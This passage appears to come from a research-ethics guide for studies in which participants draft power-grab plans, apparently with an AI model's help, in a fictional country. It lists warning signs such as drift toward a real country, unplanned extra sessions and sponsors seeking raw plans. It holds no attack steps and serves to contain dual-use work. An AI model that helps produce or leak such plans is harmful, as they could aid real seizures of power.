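Someone will probably propose a full-plan trial to confirm the result. The panel should refuse, because the developer has already acted and the new trial would produce the plans the reviewer rejected at the start. If legislators later face a different decision that the component trial can't inform, they can ask for a new proposal and review.

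### Signs that the study is going wrong

A study's fictional country can come to resemble a real one through a series of reasonable requests. A judge says the invented finance ministry is unrealistic, so a researcher adds rules from a real one. A former official supplies an organization chart from memory, and participants start calling the fictional leader by a real president's name. The team should pause when it notices any of this and ask outsiders again which country the briefing describes.

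Extra sessions are another warning sign, even when participants want them. In the BBC study, the prisoners broke out on the sixth day and ended the guards' rule. The planned experiment was complete, but most participants wanted to continue as a self-governing commune, and the ethics panel did not object. By the commune's second morning, according to Reicher and Haslam (2006), four participants were planning a harsher regime with themselves as guards. The rules prohibited the force they would have needed to impose it, so the experimenters ended the study on the eighth day and spent another day debriefing everyone.

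The extension produced one of the study's most interesting findings, which shows how tempting it is to continue. But in a power-grab trial, participants in an unplanned session could practise something no reviewer had considered. The dual-use panel should approve any extension before it begins, even one that only adds a few participants to clarify a borderline result.

Participants who keep notes may only want to remember where they left off, and the team can give them a notebook that stays in the room. The team should be more concerned if someone rewrites their notes at home, photographs a screen or asks another participant about the other tasks. Someone who describes their task to a chatbot also sends part of the study to the chatbot's company, which may be the one the reviewer removed as host.

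Judges can also cause trouble by adding suggestions for improvement to their scores. If they do, the researchers should delete the suggestions and remind the judges to enter only numbers.

The clearest warning sign is a sponsor asking for participants' raw plans. The sponsor may legitimately want to check the scoring or improve the model's safeguards, but neither requires the raw plans. An independent statistician can check the scoring, and the safeguards staff can use the prompts they may see under the disclosure table. If the sponsor still insists on the plans, or hints that the next payment depends on them, the university should stop the sessions, lock the files and tell the auditor the same day.
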